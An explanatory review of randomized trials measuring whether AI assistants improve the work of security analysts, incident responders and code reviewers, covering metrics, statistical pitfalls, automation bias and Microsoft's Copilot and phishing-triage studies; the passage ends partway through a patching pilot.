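# Do AI assistants make defenders better? Controlled studies in cybersecurity and biosecurity

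## What is a defender uplift study, and how is one read?

A defender uplift study tests whether an AI system helps people whose job is to prevent, detect, investigate or repair harm. Researchers have some of them do a task with the AI system and others do the same task without it, then compare the results. The participants may be security analysts who watch a company's network, programmers who check code for flaws, or public-health staff who trace an outbreak. Researchers may measure how many attacks the participants catch, how many false alarms they raise, or how long they take.

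Experiments of this type began with the opposite worry, that AI would help people do damage. The AI Safety Institute (2024), a British government body set up in November 2023, included misuse in its first testing agenda and limited that topic to chemical and biological capabilities and offensive hacking. Testing models on their own could not establish how large the danger was. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A trial with people was still needed to find out whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work that they could not do without it. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run such trials or were running them. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed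 concerned help to an attacker.

Such trials cover only attack. The AI Safety Institute expected better models to strengthen defence too, but said it was an open question which would improve faster. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on hacking exercises, points out that tests of attack alone leave out any help AI gives defenders.

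### A disputed word

Because of this history, some sources use "uplift" for help with harmful tasks, while others use it more broadly. In 2024, the AI Safety Institute used human uplift evaluations to assess how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks, compared with existing tools such as internet search. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) has the same focus but uses the more explicit term "harmful capability uplift", defined as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. Paskov and colleagues use "uplift" for any effect of AI on human performance relative to a control group, whatever the task. The British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, now also uses the word more broadly. In its *AI and the future of work*, a pilot study of everyday workplace tasks, "uplift" refers to better-quality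 work.

In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Gipiškis and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "treatment effect", which can be positive or negative, to "uplift", which presumes improvement. They argue that this presumption can affect how researchers design, analyse and report a study. They also note that OpenAI rarely uses "uplift", and when it does, it means a change from one model version to the next, with no comparison of human performance.

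The objection is fair. Paskov and colleagues themselves call the term a misnomer, because some of these studies find no gain, and the AI Safety Institute warned early on that language models are often wrong and may even degrade a novice's capability. But the term is now in common use, so here uplift means the change in anyone's performance caused by access to an AI system, and it can be zero or negative.

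### Who the defenders are

Defenders in computer security typically work in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems and investigates alerts generated by software. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. Tier 1 analysts do the triage, sorting alerts into those that need more work and those they can close. Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, using logs to work out what an intruder did, which machines and accounts the intruder reached, and what to shut off. Tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for intruders that no alert has revealed.

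Nearly all alerts that reach tier 1 analysts are noise. Ndichu and colleagues report that only about 0.01% of daily alerts at one large site were linked to a true attack. With so many alerts, analysts start to skim by severity score or suppress whole classes of alert, and a careful intruder can go unnoticed because the analysts no longer read the relevant alerts.

Other defenders work earlier in the process or in another field. A code reviewer checks proposed changes to a program for mistakes that an attacker could exploit. When someone finds such a flaw, an engineer writes a patch that fixes it without breaking anything else, and administrators install it. At companies that make synthetic DNA to order, staff compare the requested sequences with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, investigate the customer if something matches, and decide whether to ship the order. An epidemiologist investigating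 an outbreak decides what qualifies as a case, counts the cases, interviews the sick and tries to trace a common source.

AI can be used in this work as an assistant, which answers questions from the person doing the task, or as an agent, which carries out steps of the task itself. Security staff seem more comfortable with assistants. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to language models over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help with interpreting machine data and with wording, and kept the decisions for themselves. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of 25 practitioners, most valued language models for reporting and summarising threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. Query logs and opinions cannot show whether AI improved the work.

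### Why researchers assign people by chance

To measure uplift, researchers need to know how the same kind of people would have done without the AI. A randomized controlled trial randomly assigns participants to a treatment group, which has the AI, or a control group, which has only the other tools that the researchers allow. Random assignment spreads differences in skill and motivation across both groups, so that on average the groups differ only in access to the AI. Fifteen of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were randomized controlled trials.

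These studies compare people who had the AI available with people who did not. Some people in the treatment group may ignore the tool, but dropping them from the analysis would undo the random assignment, since they may be the most confident experts. Gipiškis and colleagues therefore want the main result to count everyone in the group to which they were randomly assigned, a rule statisticians call intention to treat. People in the control group may also use AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI and that control participants can open a commercial chatbot after hours. Where this helps the control group, the measured difference shrinks.

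Most trials are between-subjects, meaning each participant works under only one condition. For example, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a Microsoft study of the company's own product, divided 167 security analysts among three groups. In a crossover trial, each participant works under both conditions, in random order. Comparing participants with themselves removes much of the noise caused by differences in skill, so the trial needs fewer people. But the first round can affect the second, because participants learn the task or pick up habits from the AI and carry them into the round without it. A crossover trial also needs two sets of cases of equal difficulty. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), a study of phishing and intrusion detection, each participant did the task once alone and once with a language model. The results of such a design depend heavily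 on the order, because if everyone works alone first, improvement from practice can be mistaken for a benefit of the AI.

A before-and-after comparison has this weakness and several others. Suppose a security team buys an AI assistant after an unusually bad quarter and closes incidents 30% faster in the next one. The analysts have had three more months of practice, and a phishing campaign may have ended in the meantime. An unusually bad quarter is also partly bad luck, so the next one would probably have looked better even without the assistant, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. A control group measured over the same months would improve for the same reasons, so subtracting its improvement leaves the part due to the AI. This is why Gipiškis and colleagues insist that an earlier measurement of the same people, often called a "baseline" in the literature, is no substitute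 for a randomized control group.

### Speed, accuracy, precision and recall

As an invented example, suppose an analyst receives 100 emails that employees have reported as suspicious, 12 of which are malicious. (This proportion is realistic, as Bono found 11.88% in a random sample from live operations.) Working alone, she takes 100 minutes and flags 20 emails as malicious. Nine of them are, and she misses three others. A comparable analyst with an AI assistant takes 60 minutes and flags 15 emails. Ten of them are malicious, and he misses two others.

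| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails caught, of 12 | 9 | 10 | +1 |
| Harmless emails flagged, of 88 | 11 | 5 | −6 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 93% | +7 points |
| Precision | 45% | 67% | +22 points |
| Recall | 75% | 83% | +8 points |
| F1 | 0.56 | 0.74 | +0.18 |
| Time | 100 min | 60 min | −40 min |
| Malicious emails caught per minute | 0.09 | 0.17 | 1.85 times |

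Accuracy is the share of all 100 verdicts that are right. It is the most familiar measure but close to useless here, because an analyst who closed every email unread would be right 88 times, more often than the analyst who worked alone. Precision is the share of flagged emails that are bad, which is 9 of 20 for the analyst working alone and 10 of 15 for the one with the assistant. Recall is the share of bad emails that the analyst flagged, which is 9 of 12 alone and 10 of 12 with the assistant. It is easy to raise either precision or recall while lowering the other. An analyst who flagged all 100 emails would have perfect recall but only 12% precision.

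F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low when either is low. The analyst who flags everything gets an F1 of only 0.21, although the ordinary average of her precision and recall is 0.56. F1 weights the two equally, but a security team may care more about recall, because a missed attack usually does far more harm than a false alarm.

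Precision also depends on how rare the bad items are. If the unaided analyst reviewed a million alerts with the same skill, and 0.01% of them were real, as at the site that Ndichu and colleagues describe, she would catch 75 of the 100 real attacks and raise about 125,000 false alarms. Roughly one flag in 1,670 would be right. Expecting a good detector to stay precise when attacks are this rare is the base-rate fallacy. The effect of rarity is also a reason to be cautious about any precision or F1 score from a trial whose emails included a much higher share of attacks than a working queue would.

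### One result, several headlines

Researchers can report the invented result above as an 85% gain in productivity, an eight-point rise in recall, a third fewer missed attacks or 40 minutes saved. All four are correct, but the rise in recall and the drop in missed attacks both come from catching one more email. Ratios sound largest, particularly when the starting figure is small. The productivity ratio, which compares catches per minute, also mixes speed with protection. If the assisted analyst had caught only eight malicious emails in his 60 minutes, he would have missed more attacks than his colleague but still been 48% more productive.

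The same thing happens with real data. Bono reports up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per analyst minute, and a 77% improvement in F1, from 0.53 to 0.93. The 6.5 figure applies when about 12% of the emails are malicious. At 20%, with everything else unchanged, it falls to 4.0, because the agent saves time by clearing away harmless mail and there is less of it to clear. In the AI Security Institute's pilot study, 500 people did workplace tasks with or without a language model from early 2025. The AI group scored 25% higher on quality and 61% higher on points per minute, with no statistically significant difference in time. On the one task where the AI saved time, it saved 42%, but quality did not improve.

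### How sure the numbers are

A trial tests a few dozen or a few hundred of the people who might have taken part, and a different sample would have given a different estimate. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the estimate. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The p-value, which many papers report instead, is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the AI had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when that probability is below 0.05. Gipiškis and colleagues want a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI.

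Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect that really exists. It depends on the number of participants and the size of the effect, which is commonly measured in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals differ from one another. An effect of 0.4 standard deviations would put the average analyst with AI ahead of about two-thirds of those without it. Gipiškis and colleagues put the chance of detecting that effect at less than 20% in a trial with 30 people in each group. That figure fits their strict significance threshold; at the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance is about one in three. The median study in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants, and if they were split evenly into two groups, the chance would be only slightly above 50%. Small trials also tend to overestimate the effects they detect, because an effect has to look large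 in them to reach significance.

A finding of "no significant difference" can therefore mean very little. Bono estimated how analysts' recall would change if the agent's precision and recall were both 80%. Analysts with the agent scored four percentage points below the control group, with a p-value of 0.497, and he took this as a sign that the agent raised productivity without reducing protection. (With a flawless agent, recall rose.) The effect and its p-value imply a 95% interval from roughly 16 points worse to 8 points better. Bono had set out to learn whether recall would stay within a narrow band, for instance three points either side of manual work. The interval is too wide to settle this, since the agent might help modestly or might lead analysts to miss an extra one in every six malicious emails.

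## Do security analysts and incident responders work better with AI?

Most of the randomized trials on this question come from Microsoft, which tested its own products on outside security staff between 2023 and 2025. In these trials, people with AI wrote fuller incident summaries, raised fewer false alarms and, in the earlier studies, finished sooner. There is weaker evidence that AI helps experienced analysts catch more attacks. Microsoft's largest reported gain, 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute, depends on letting the AI close most cases before an analyst sees them.

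### Copilot for Security, 2023–24

The oldest trials are now mainly of historical interest, because an assistant nearly three years old is a poor guide to current ones. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) reports two trials of Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's Defender XDR, a console for viewing alerts and investigating incidents. The first, in October 2023, tested 149 novices with basic IT skills. The second, in December 2023 and January 2024, tested 147 professionals, three-quarters of whom had at least five years' experience. Both trials randomly assigned participants to use Defender with Copilot or Defender alone. The white paper doesn't name the language model behind Copilot.

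The researchers staged two attacks in a test copy of Defender. In one, an intruder moved from machine to machine and spread ransomware. In the other, a fraudster took over an employee's mailbox, sent scam emails from it and deleted the evidence. Participants answered multiple-choice questions on what the attacker's scripts did, the facts of the incident and how to respond. Each topic was worth five points. Participants also wrote a summary of the incident. Security experts listed 15 key facts that a summary should contain, and a language model counted how many each summary included.

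| Task | Professionals' score, without → with Copilot | Time saved | Novices' score, without → with Copilot | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script analysis (of 5) | 3.54 → 3.97 | 10%* | 2.87 → 3.84 | 22% |
| Incident report (of 5) | 3.15 → 3.13* | 21% | 2.88 → 3.59 | 17% |
| Response (of 5) | 2.95 → 2.97* | −26% (slower) | 2.70 → 3.87 | 19%* |
| Summary (key facts, of 15) | 4.67 → 6.95 | 46% | 5.89 → 10.61 | 29%* |
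| Overall (multiple-choice score of 15; time for all tasks) | 9.07 → 9.74 | 23% | 7.15 → 9.67 | 26% |

*Not statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

(The three section averages add up to more than the overall average in every group, and the white paper does not explain why.)

With Copilot, novices scored 35% higher on multiple-choice questions and professionals scored 7% higher, or two-thirds of a point out of 15. The professionals clearly gained only in the script analysis section. Edelman and colleagues expected the novice results to overstate Copilot's benefit. Beginners had more room to improve, and the tasks closely matched Copilot's features. The questions told participants what to find out, but analysts at work must first decide that for themselves. The professionals also worked without their usual tools.

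The summary scores need more caution. Participants with Copilot could paste in the summary it had written, so the count of facts may reflect Copilot's writing more than the analyst's understanding. The score also measured only recall of the key facts, because the researchers did not ask the grading model to look for unsupported claims. An invented detail would not have lowered it. The novices' summaries contained more of the key facts than the professionals' did, with or without Copilot. Novices are unlikely to have understood the attacks better, so the count may partly reflect length or effort.

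The time savings depend on a statistical adjustment. Some people in the control groups gave up on hard questions and guessed, which is quick but not useful. Edelman and colleagues therefore used the relationship between time and accuracy within the control group to estimate how long its members would have needed to match the Copilot group's accuracy, then compared that estimate with the Copilot group's actual time. This assumes that hurried participants would have been as accurate as slower ones if they had taken more time, although the two may also differ in skill. Before any adjustment, novices with Copilot finished only five minutes sooner than those without it. On average, the Copilot users estimated that it had saved them 38 minutes.

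Professionals took longer on the response task with Copilot than without it. The researchers thought this might be because the task was by far the shortest of the four and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open. Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot*, a summary sheet for customers, lists the time saved on only the other three tasks.

Ndichu and colleagues classify the Copilot trial as "vendor or preprint production evidence", although it took place in a simulated environment rather than in production. Random assignment still makes it stronger evidence than a customer testimonial. It supports the modest claim that an assistant from late 2023 helped beginners a good deal and helped professionals mainly to read scripts and write summaries. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) describes a similar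 trial with 181 freelance IT administrators. Those given Copilot were 35% more accurate and took 30% less time, even though a quarter of the control group said they had used another AI tool, usually ChatGPT.

### The phishing triage trial, 2025

Bono tested Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, which examines each email that employees report as suspicious, decides whether it is malicious and writes a short explanation. In normal use, the agent closes the emails it judges harmless, and analysts review only the rest. Bono's paper, dated October 2025, describes a version from before the product's general release and does not name the underlying model.

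Bono started with a random sample of 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders found that 11 were malicious and 82 harmless. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant errors to see how analysts react when it is wrong. He took ten of the malicious emails, changed the agent's verdict to "non-malicious" and attached a plausible explanation. For example, he gave an email impersonating Microsoft 365 the explanation that the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. He used a similar method to make it look as though the agent had flagged five harmless emails.

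Each of the 167 analysts then judged 25 emails. Four were malicious emails the agent had flagged, and 19 were harmless ones it had cleared. The other two were planted errors, one malicious email the agent appeared to have cleared and one harmless email it appeared to have flagged. The agent therefore seemed to have 80% precision and 80% recall, close to Microsoft's internal measurements on larger samples.

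Chance placed the analysts in one of three groups:

- **Control** (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- **Aware** (56 analysts) saw the five flagged emails first, then the 20 cleared ones, along with the agent's verdicts and explanations. Bono told them that about 80% of its malicious verdicts and 95% of its non-malicious verdicts were correct, which matched their queues exactly.
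- **Blind** (59 analysts) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group but without the verdicts, the explanations or any mention of AI.

For each email, the analysts could open a folder with screenshots, the message text, a list of links and safe copies of any attachments. They had to choose "malicious" or "non-malicious" and could not go back.

Bono paid for both speed and accuracy. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. He ranked them on points and on speed, multiplied the two percentiles and paid the top tenth $85. The next two tenths got $70 and $55, and everyone else who made a good-faith effort got $35. The weighting reflects the greater harm of a missed attack, but it also gives analysts a reason to flag emails that are probably harmless. If an analyst thinks an email has a probability q of being malicious, flagging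 it earns 4q points on average and clearing it earns 1 − q, so flagging earns more whenever q is above 20%. This may be one reason the Control group flagged about a third of the harmless emails.

Bono excluded 13 people who scored below 40%, which he describes as well below what guessing would score. Three were in the Aware group, six in Blind and four in Control. He reports that excluding them did not affect the qualitative results. Excluding people because of their scores weakens the random assignment, though probably only slightly with so few exclusions. Bono does not make clear whether the 167 participants include these 13.

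### Where "6.5 times" comes from

Bono calculated the 6.5 figure afterwards for the product's normal workflow, in which analysts see only the emails the agent has flagged. With the original 93 emails and a perfect agent, they would open 11 and not see the other 82. The Aware analysts judged all 25 emails, and the figure does not measure how quickly they did so.

For the Control group, the number of malicious emails found per minute is

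p × r / (p × m + (1 − p) × h)

where p is the share of emails that are malicious, r is the share of those that analysts catch, and m and h are the average minutes they spend on a malicious and a harmless email. For the Aware group it is

π × a / (π × c + (1 − π) × w)

where π is the agent's precision, a is the share of correctly flagged emails that analysts confirm, and c and w are the average minutes they spend on a correctly and a wrongly flagged email. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the productivity gain.

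In Bono's table of times, the Control group averages 1.9 for a malicious email and 2.4 for a harmless one, and the Aware group averages 2.8 and 1.8. The table labels these as seconds, but the unit is almost certainly minutes. Five emails at 2.8 and 20 at 1.8 add up to 50, close to the table's figure of 50.5 for the whole queue, and nobody could open folders, read evidence and triage 25 emails in 50 seconds.

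At those speeds, the Control group would need 218 minutes to read all 93 emails. With its recall of 79%, it would find 8.7 of the 11 malicious ones, or one every 25 minutes. Aware analysts who opened only the 11 flagged emails would need 31 minutes and, confirming 88% of them, would find 9.7, or one every 3.2 minutes, which is 7.9 times the Control group's rate. Bono's result is lower, presumably because he used the time spent on correctly flagged emails, which the paper does not report separately. Either way, nearly all the gain comes from skipping 82 harmless emails rather than from finding one more malicious email.

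The Blind group saw no verdicts or explanations, so Bono could apply the same filter to its results to see how much the filter alone improved productivity. The filter accounted for 83% of the gain, and the agent's verdicts and explanations accounted for the other 17%.

The gain shrinks as the agent becomes less accurate or attacks become more common. With 80% precision and recall, it falls from 6.5 to 5.0 times. If, in addition, 20% of the emails are malicious, it falls to 3.1 times, and at 30% it is between 2.0 and 2.6 times, depending on the agent's precision. The formula does not include recall, so an agent that flagged only the two most obvious of the 11 attacks among the 93 emails and closed the other nine could score as high as a perfect one.

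The Aware group took 50.5 minutes to work through the whole queue, and the Control group took 56.9. This 11% saving could easily be due to chance (p = 0.471). The agent did change how analysts used their time. The Aware group spent 53% longer on each malicious email and about 24% less time on each harmless one, though only the first difference was statistically significant.

### Fewer false alarms, but not clearly more attacks caught

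Bono calculated the main accuracy results for the same workflow, treating every email that the agent cleared as closed without review.

| Measure | Control | Aware, perfect agent | Aware, agent with 80% precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The middle column shows perfect precision because of the setup. When a perfect agent chooses the emails, analysts see only malicious ones, so even an analyst who flagged everything would raise no false alarms. Perfect precision alone would have raised F1 to 0.88 if recall had stayed at 0.79. The comparison also disadvantages the Control group, because F1 weights precision and recall equally while the pay scheme encouraged analysts to accept false alarms.

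The improvement in recall is uncertain. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates that a perfect agent raised recall by 13 percentage points (p = 0.045). But when he compares the groups on the malicious emails that the agent correctly flagged, Aware analysts recognised 88% and Control analysts 82% (p = 0.367). The two calculations cover nearly the same judgments, but only the first is statistically significant. The sample also had only 11 malicious emails, all from one company, so a few unusually easy or hard ones could shift the result.

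If the agent misses malicious emails, analysts can't catch them. An agent with 80% recall closes one malicious email in five before anyone reads it. Analysts confirm 88% of the rest, which gives the 0.70 in the table (0.80 × 0.88). This is nine points below the Control group. After Bono adjusts for experience, the gap is four points and inconclusive.

Bono's breakdown by type of email also makes it possible to compare the groups when both read everything.

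| Average for a 25-email queue | Control, all emails | Aware, all emails | Aware, flagged emails only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails caught, of 5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Harmless emails flagged, of 20 | 7.1 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Minutes | 56.9 | 50.5 | about 14 |

(The last time assumes that analysts spend as long on each flagged email as the Aware group spent on the average malicious one.)

Comparing the first two columns is the closest the trial comes to measuring uplift, because both groups did the same work. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts raised fewer than half as many false alarms, but they caught the same number of attacks and may not have been faster. The third column shows a different division of labour, in which analysts save about three-quarters of their time but miss more attacks.

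### What analysts did with the agent's mistakes

The planted errors test for automation bias, which is accepting a machine's verdict when one's own check would have shown it was wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies of older automated systems in fields such as aviation found that people showed this bias both by overlooking problems the systems failed to flag and by acting on their incorrect advice.

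Bono found clear evidence of the first. When the agent appeared to have cleared a malicious email, 46% of the Aware group missed it, compared with 17% of the Control group. Each analyst saw one such email, so about 26 of 56 people missed it in the Aware group and 9 of 52 in the Control group. The 29-percentage-point difference had a p-value of 0.001. Most Control analysts recognised these emails without help, so the Aware group had the skills to do the same.

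The test for the second form was inconclusive. When the agent had wrongly flagged a harmless email, 54% of the Aware group and 48% of the Control group called it malicious. Bono concludes that analysts did not accept the agent's malicious verdicts without checking them. They spent longer on malicious emails, which supports his conclusion. But the percentages imply a 95% interval from about 13 points lower to 25 points higher in the Aware group than in the Control group. The trial could therefore have missed a sizeable effect, especially since it used only five such emails.

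The Aware analysts had reason to trust the agent, since Bono had truthfully told them that 95% of its non-malicious verdicts were correct. Among the 19 emails it had rightly cleared, they wrongly flagged about four fewer than Control analysts did. They were also more likely to miss the one planted attack, but they avoided about 14 false alarms for each additional attack they missed. That was worthwhile under the trial's pay scheme, which valued a malicious email at four harmless ones, but it wouldn't be for a security team that considers a missed attack more than 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

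Bono instead concludes from these results that there is little point in showing analysts the emails the agent has cleared, since they tend to agree with its verdict. His timings partly support this. Reading the 20 cleared emails took an Aware analyst about 36 minutes and uncovered the planted attack 54% of the time, or roughly one attack for every 67 minutes of work. On the flagged emails, the same analyst found an attack about every four minutes. But if nobody reads the cleared emails, the planted attack goes uncaught. Whether intercepting one more phishing email is worth an hour of an analyst's time depends on what the email could do and what else the analyst could be doing.

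Another approach is to give analysts evidence that does not come from the AI. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes an assistant for classifying intrusion alerts that explains which features of an alert point to an attack. Participants in the user studies also saw historical statistics for those features, calculated without AI, so that they could check the explanations and would be less likely to accept them passively. Bono's Aware analysts also had independent evidence, in the folder for each email, but nearly half still missed the planted attack. Such evidence may not be enough if a reassuring verdict gives analysts little reason to examine it.

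### Writing up real incidents

After an attack, incident responders have to write an accurate account of what happened. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) studied this task with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. According to *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, the summaries the AI wrote alone in this study often omitted critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts and the AI wrote them together, the work could take less effort and produce more readable and consistent summaries.

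Using real incidents is an advantage over the Copilot trials, where every participant summarised material from the same staged attacks. However, only 18 analysts took part, so the results may depend heavily on who they were. The errors that Kramer and colleagues found also cast doubt on the summary scores in the Copilot trials. Professionals with Copilot included 49% more key facts, but nobody checked whether they also included more false statements. A false detail in an incident summary can be worse than a missing one, because responders may disconnect the wrong machine or stop looking for the account the intruder used. Ndichu and colleagues recommend that studies of generative AI in security operations report how often the AI makes things up as well as how much investigation time it saves.

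### No comparable trial from 2026

As of early October 2026, no published randomized trial from this year appears to have compared security analysts or incident responders working with and without an AI agent. The closest recent trial ran in July and August 2025, when researchers randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate alerts with or without AI, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed, and Consistency*.

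Some studies from 2026 involve analysts but answer other questions. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) reports a controlled experiment that is mainly about how to present an AI's advice. It compares four ways of explaining the AI's recommendation about an alert. The researchers recorded how often participants changed their first judgment after reading the explanation. This is a useful way to study automation bias because it shows what people thought before the explanation could influence them.

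Other studies rely on analysts' accounts of their own work. *SherAgent* (2026) describes an agent that traces an attack back through system logs. Its developers surveyed ten practitioners who already checked its investigations as part of their daily work, and half said it saved them more than ten minutes per investigation. Such answers can be very unreliable, as the novices in the Copilot trial overestimated their time savings about sevenfold. *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, a field study at a university's security operations centre, measured how long work took with an AI agent but compared those times with analysts' own estimates of how long the same work takes by hand. The researchers considered controlled experiments infeasible there because they wanted to disrupt the analysts as little as possible.

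Much of the other research tests agents without analysts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compares several agents on the same 1,247 alerts. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that an agent recognised 97.1% of real attacks and compares this with a typical rate of 85–90% for tier 2 analysts, but that range comes from general operational data, not from analysts working on the same cases. Vendors also use the word "trial" for tests that may have had no control group. Before a security conference in August 2026, Stellar Cyber, which sells security software, announced that trials of its triage agent on 138,475 alerts had freed 19 minutes of every analyst hour for other work. The announcement mentions no comparison with analysts working without the agent.

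This gap matters because the analyst's job has changed since Bono's trial, in which participants checked a verdict and a short explanation for one email at a time. The newer agent in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* queries other tools an average of 4.3 times before deciding, and typically more than one query returns nothing. To catch a mistake, an analyst may need to notice that the agent searched in the wrong place or treated an empty result as a sign of safety. Bono's trial does not show how often analysts would notice such errors.

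## Do code reviewers and reverse engineers find and fix more flaws with AI?

The controlled studies of code review and reverse engineering are small and used AI models from 2023 and 2024. In the largest, AI help roughly doubled the rate at which novices figured out how an unfamiliar program worked, but it made no clear difference to experts. In another, professional developers who started from an AI-written code review reported more problems but found no more of the serious ones. A pilot study of patching had eight participants, too few to show whether AI helps.

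### How researchers score the work

A code reviewer reads the code that programmers write and comments on anything that should change before it goes into use. To test reviewers, researchers plant flaws in working programs and measure recall, the share of these flaws that each person reports. Precision, the share of a reviewer's comments that identify real problems, is harder to measure because a comment about something the researchers didn't plant may still be right, so someone has to judge whether it matters.

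A reverse engineer has to understand a program without its source code. The source may be lost or secret, or the program may be malware. Compiling source code into a file that a computer can run removes most of the names and comments that explained the code. A decompiler can reconstruct something like the original, but the reverse engineer must still work out what each function (a block of code that does one job) is for. Researchers ask participants to explain the program in writing and award points for particular facts.

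Researchers can check a patch automatically with functional tests, which check whether the program still works, and security tests, which attempt an attack. But a patch can pass because the tests are weak. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of a popular coding benchmark which found that 31% of the patches counted as successes had passed because of weak tests.

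### More comments, but no more serious flaws

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. They planted 48 flaws in 12 programs of up to 528 lines. They asked each developer to review three programs: one without AI, one starting from a review by GPT-4 and one starting from a perfect review. The researchers wrote the perfect reviews to cover every planted flaw, but told the developers that an AI had generated them. The analysis covers 24 of the developers' reviews in each condition.

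Most of the planted flaws made the code slower or harder to maintain. Some programs contained duplicated code, or documentation that did not match the code. Others had logic errors, such as a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16. The experiment therefore tests code review in general, and its results may not apply to security flaws.

| Measure | No AI | GPT-4's review | Perfect review |
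|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Issues reported per review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average minutes per review | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Reviewer's confidence (of 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews listed 8.8 issues on average, and the developers kept 7.1 of them. Most of these issues were minor. Two outside developers rated the issues from 1 (optional) to 3 (must fix before approval). The planted flaws averaged 2.2, and the other issues GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6.

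Tufano and colleagues found no difference in how many planted flaws reviewers caught, but this result is imprecise, and they warn that the study may be underpowered. Their regression estimates nearly equal odds of finding a flaw with and without GPT-4's review, with a standard error that implies a 95% interval from half the odds to double. For a reviewer who would find half the flaws alone, that interval would be consistent with finding anywhere from a third to two-thirds of them with GPT-4's review.

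Developers took longer on average with either kind of AI review, though the differences were not statistically significant. Even when the list included every planted flaw, developers had to read each comment and check it against the code. A good list might save more searching in a larger program.

Tufano and colleagues conclude that developers given GPT-4's review concentrated on the places it had flagged. These developers reported more issues than those without AI but commented on fewer different lines. They also added almost five issues of their own per review, so they did not look only in those places. Developers without AI reported 7.7 issues per review. That the assisted group added fewer is weak evidence that they searched less, because GPT-4 may already have listed some issues they would otherwise have found.

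The planted flaws are a better check. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of them on average. If the developers had kept all of those and found half of the rest, their final reviews would have contained about 71%, but they contained only 50%. The developers may have stopped searching once they had a list. GPT-4 may also have missed the same difficult flaws that people miss, so a careful search would have added little. The narrower spread of comments supports the first explanation but does not rule out the second.

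Developers given GPT-4's review found as many planted flaws as those without it, so *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) overstates the experiment's result when it calls an AI review "counterproductive" as a starting point. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have finished their own. This order should preserve their independent search, but the experiment did not test it.

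### Patches that only look right

Biolo and colleagues designed an experiment to detect "fake fixes", patches that pass the functional tests but fail a security test. Participants receive a flawed Python program from an open-source project and a description of what it should do. They must locate and identify the flaw themselves. They can run a set of visible tests as often as they like, including some that try a particular attack. When they submit their patch, the system also runs hidden tests that exploit the flaw in other ways. A patch that blocks only the attack in the visible tests should fail the hidden tests.

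The experiment is a crossover trial. After two training tasks, each participant repairs two programs with an AI chatbot and two without. One group has the chatbot for the programs that the other group repairs without it, so the researchers can compare both conditions on every program.

Biolo and colleagues expected the AI to make people faster but lead to more fake fixes. They cite a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues that gave some reason for this worry. In it, 47 participants wrote new code, and those with an early OpenAI coding model produced less secure code on four of five tasks, yet rated their work as more secure.

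The pilot tested eight PhD students with GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive model, and a limit of 20 minutes per program.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 15.6 min | 13.8 min |
| Passed functional tests | 9 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Passed all security tests | 7 of 16 (44%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Fake fixes | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Ran out of time | 5 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

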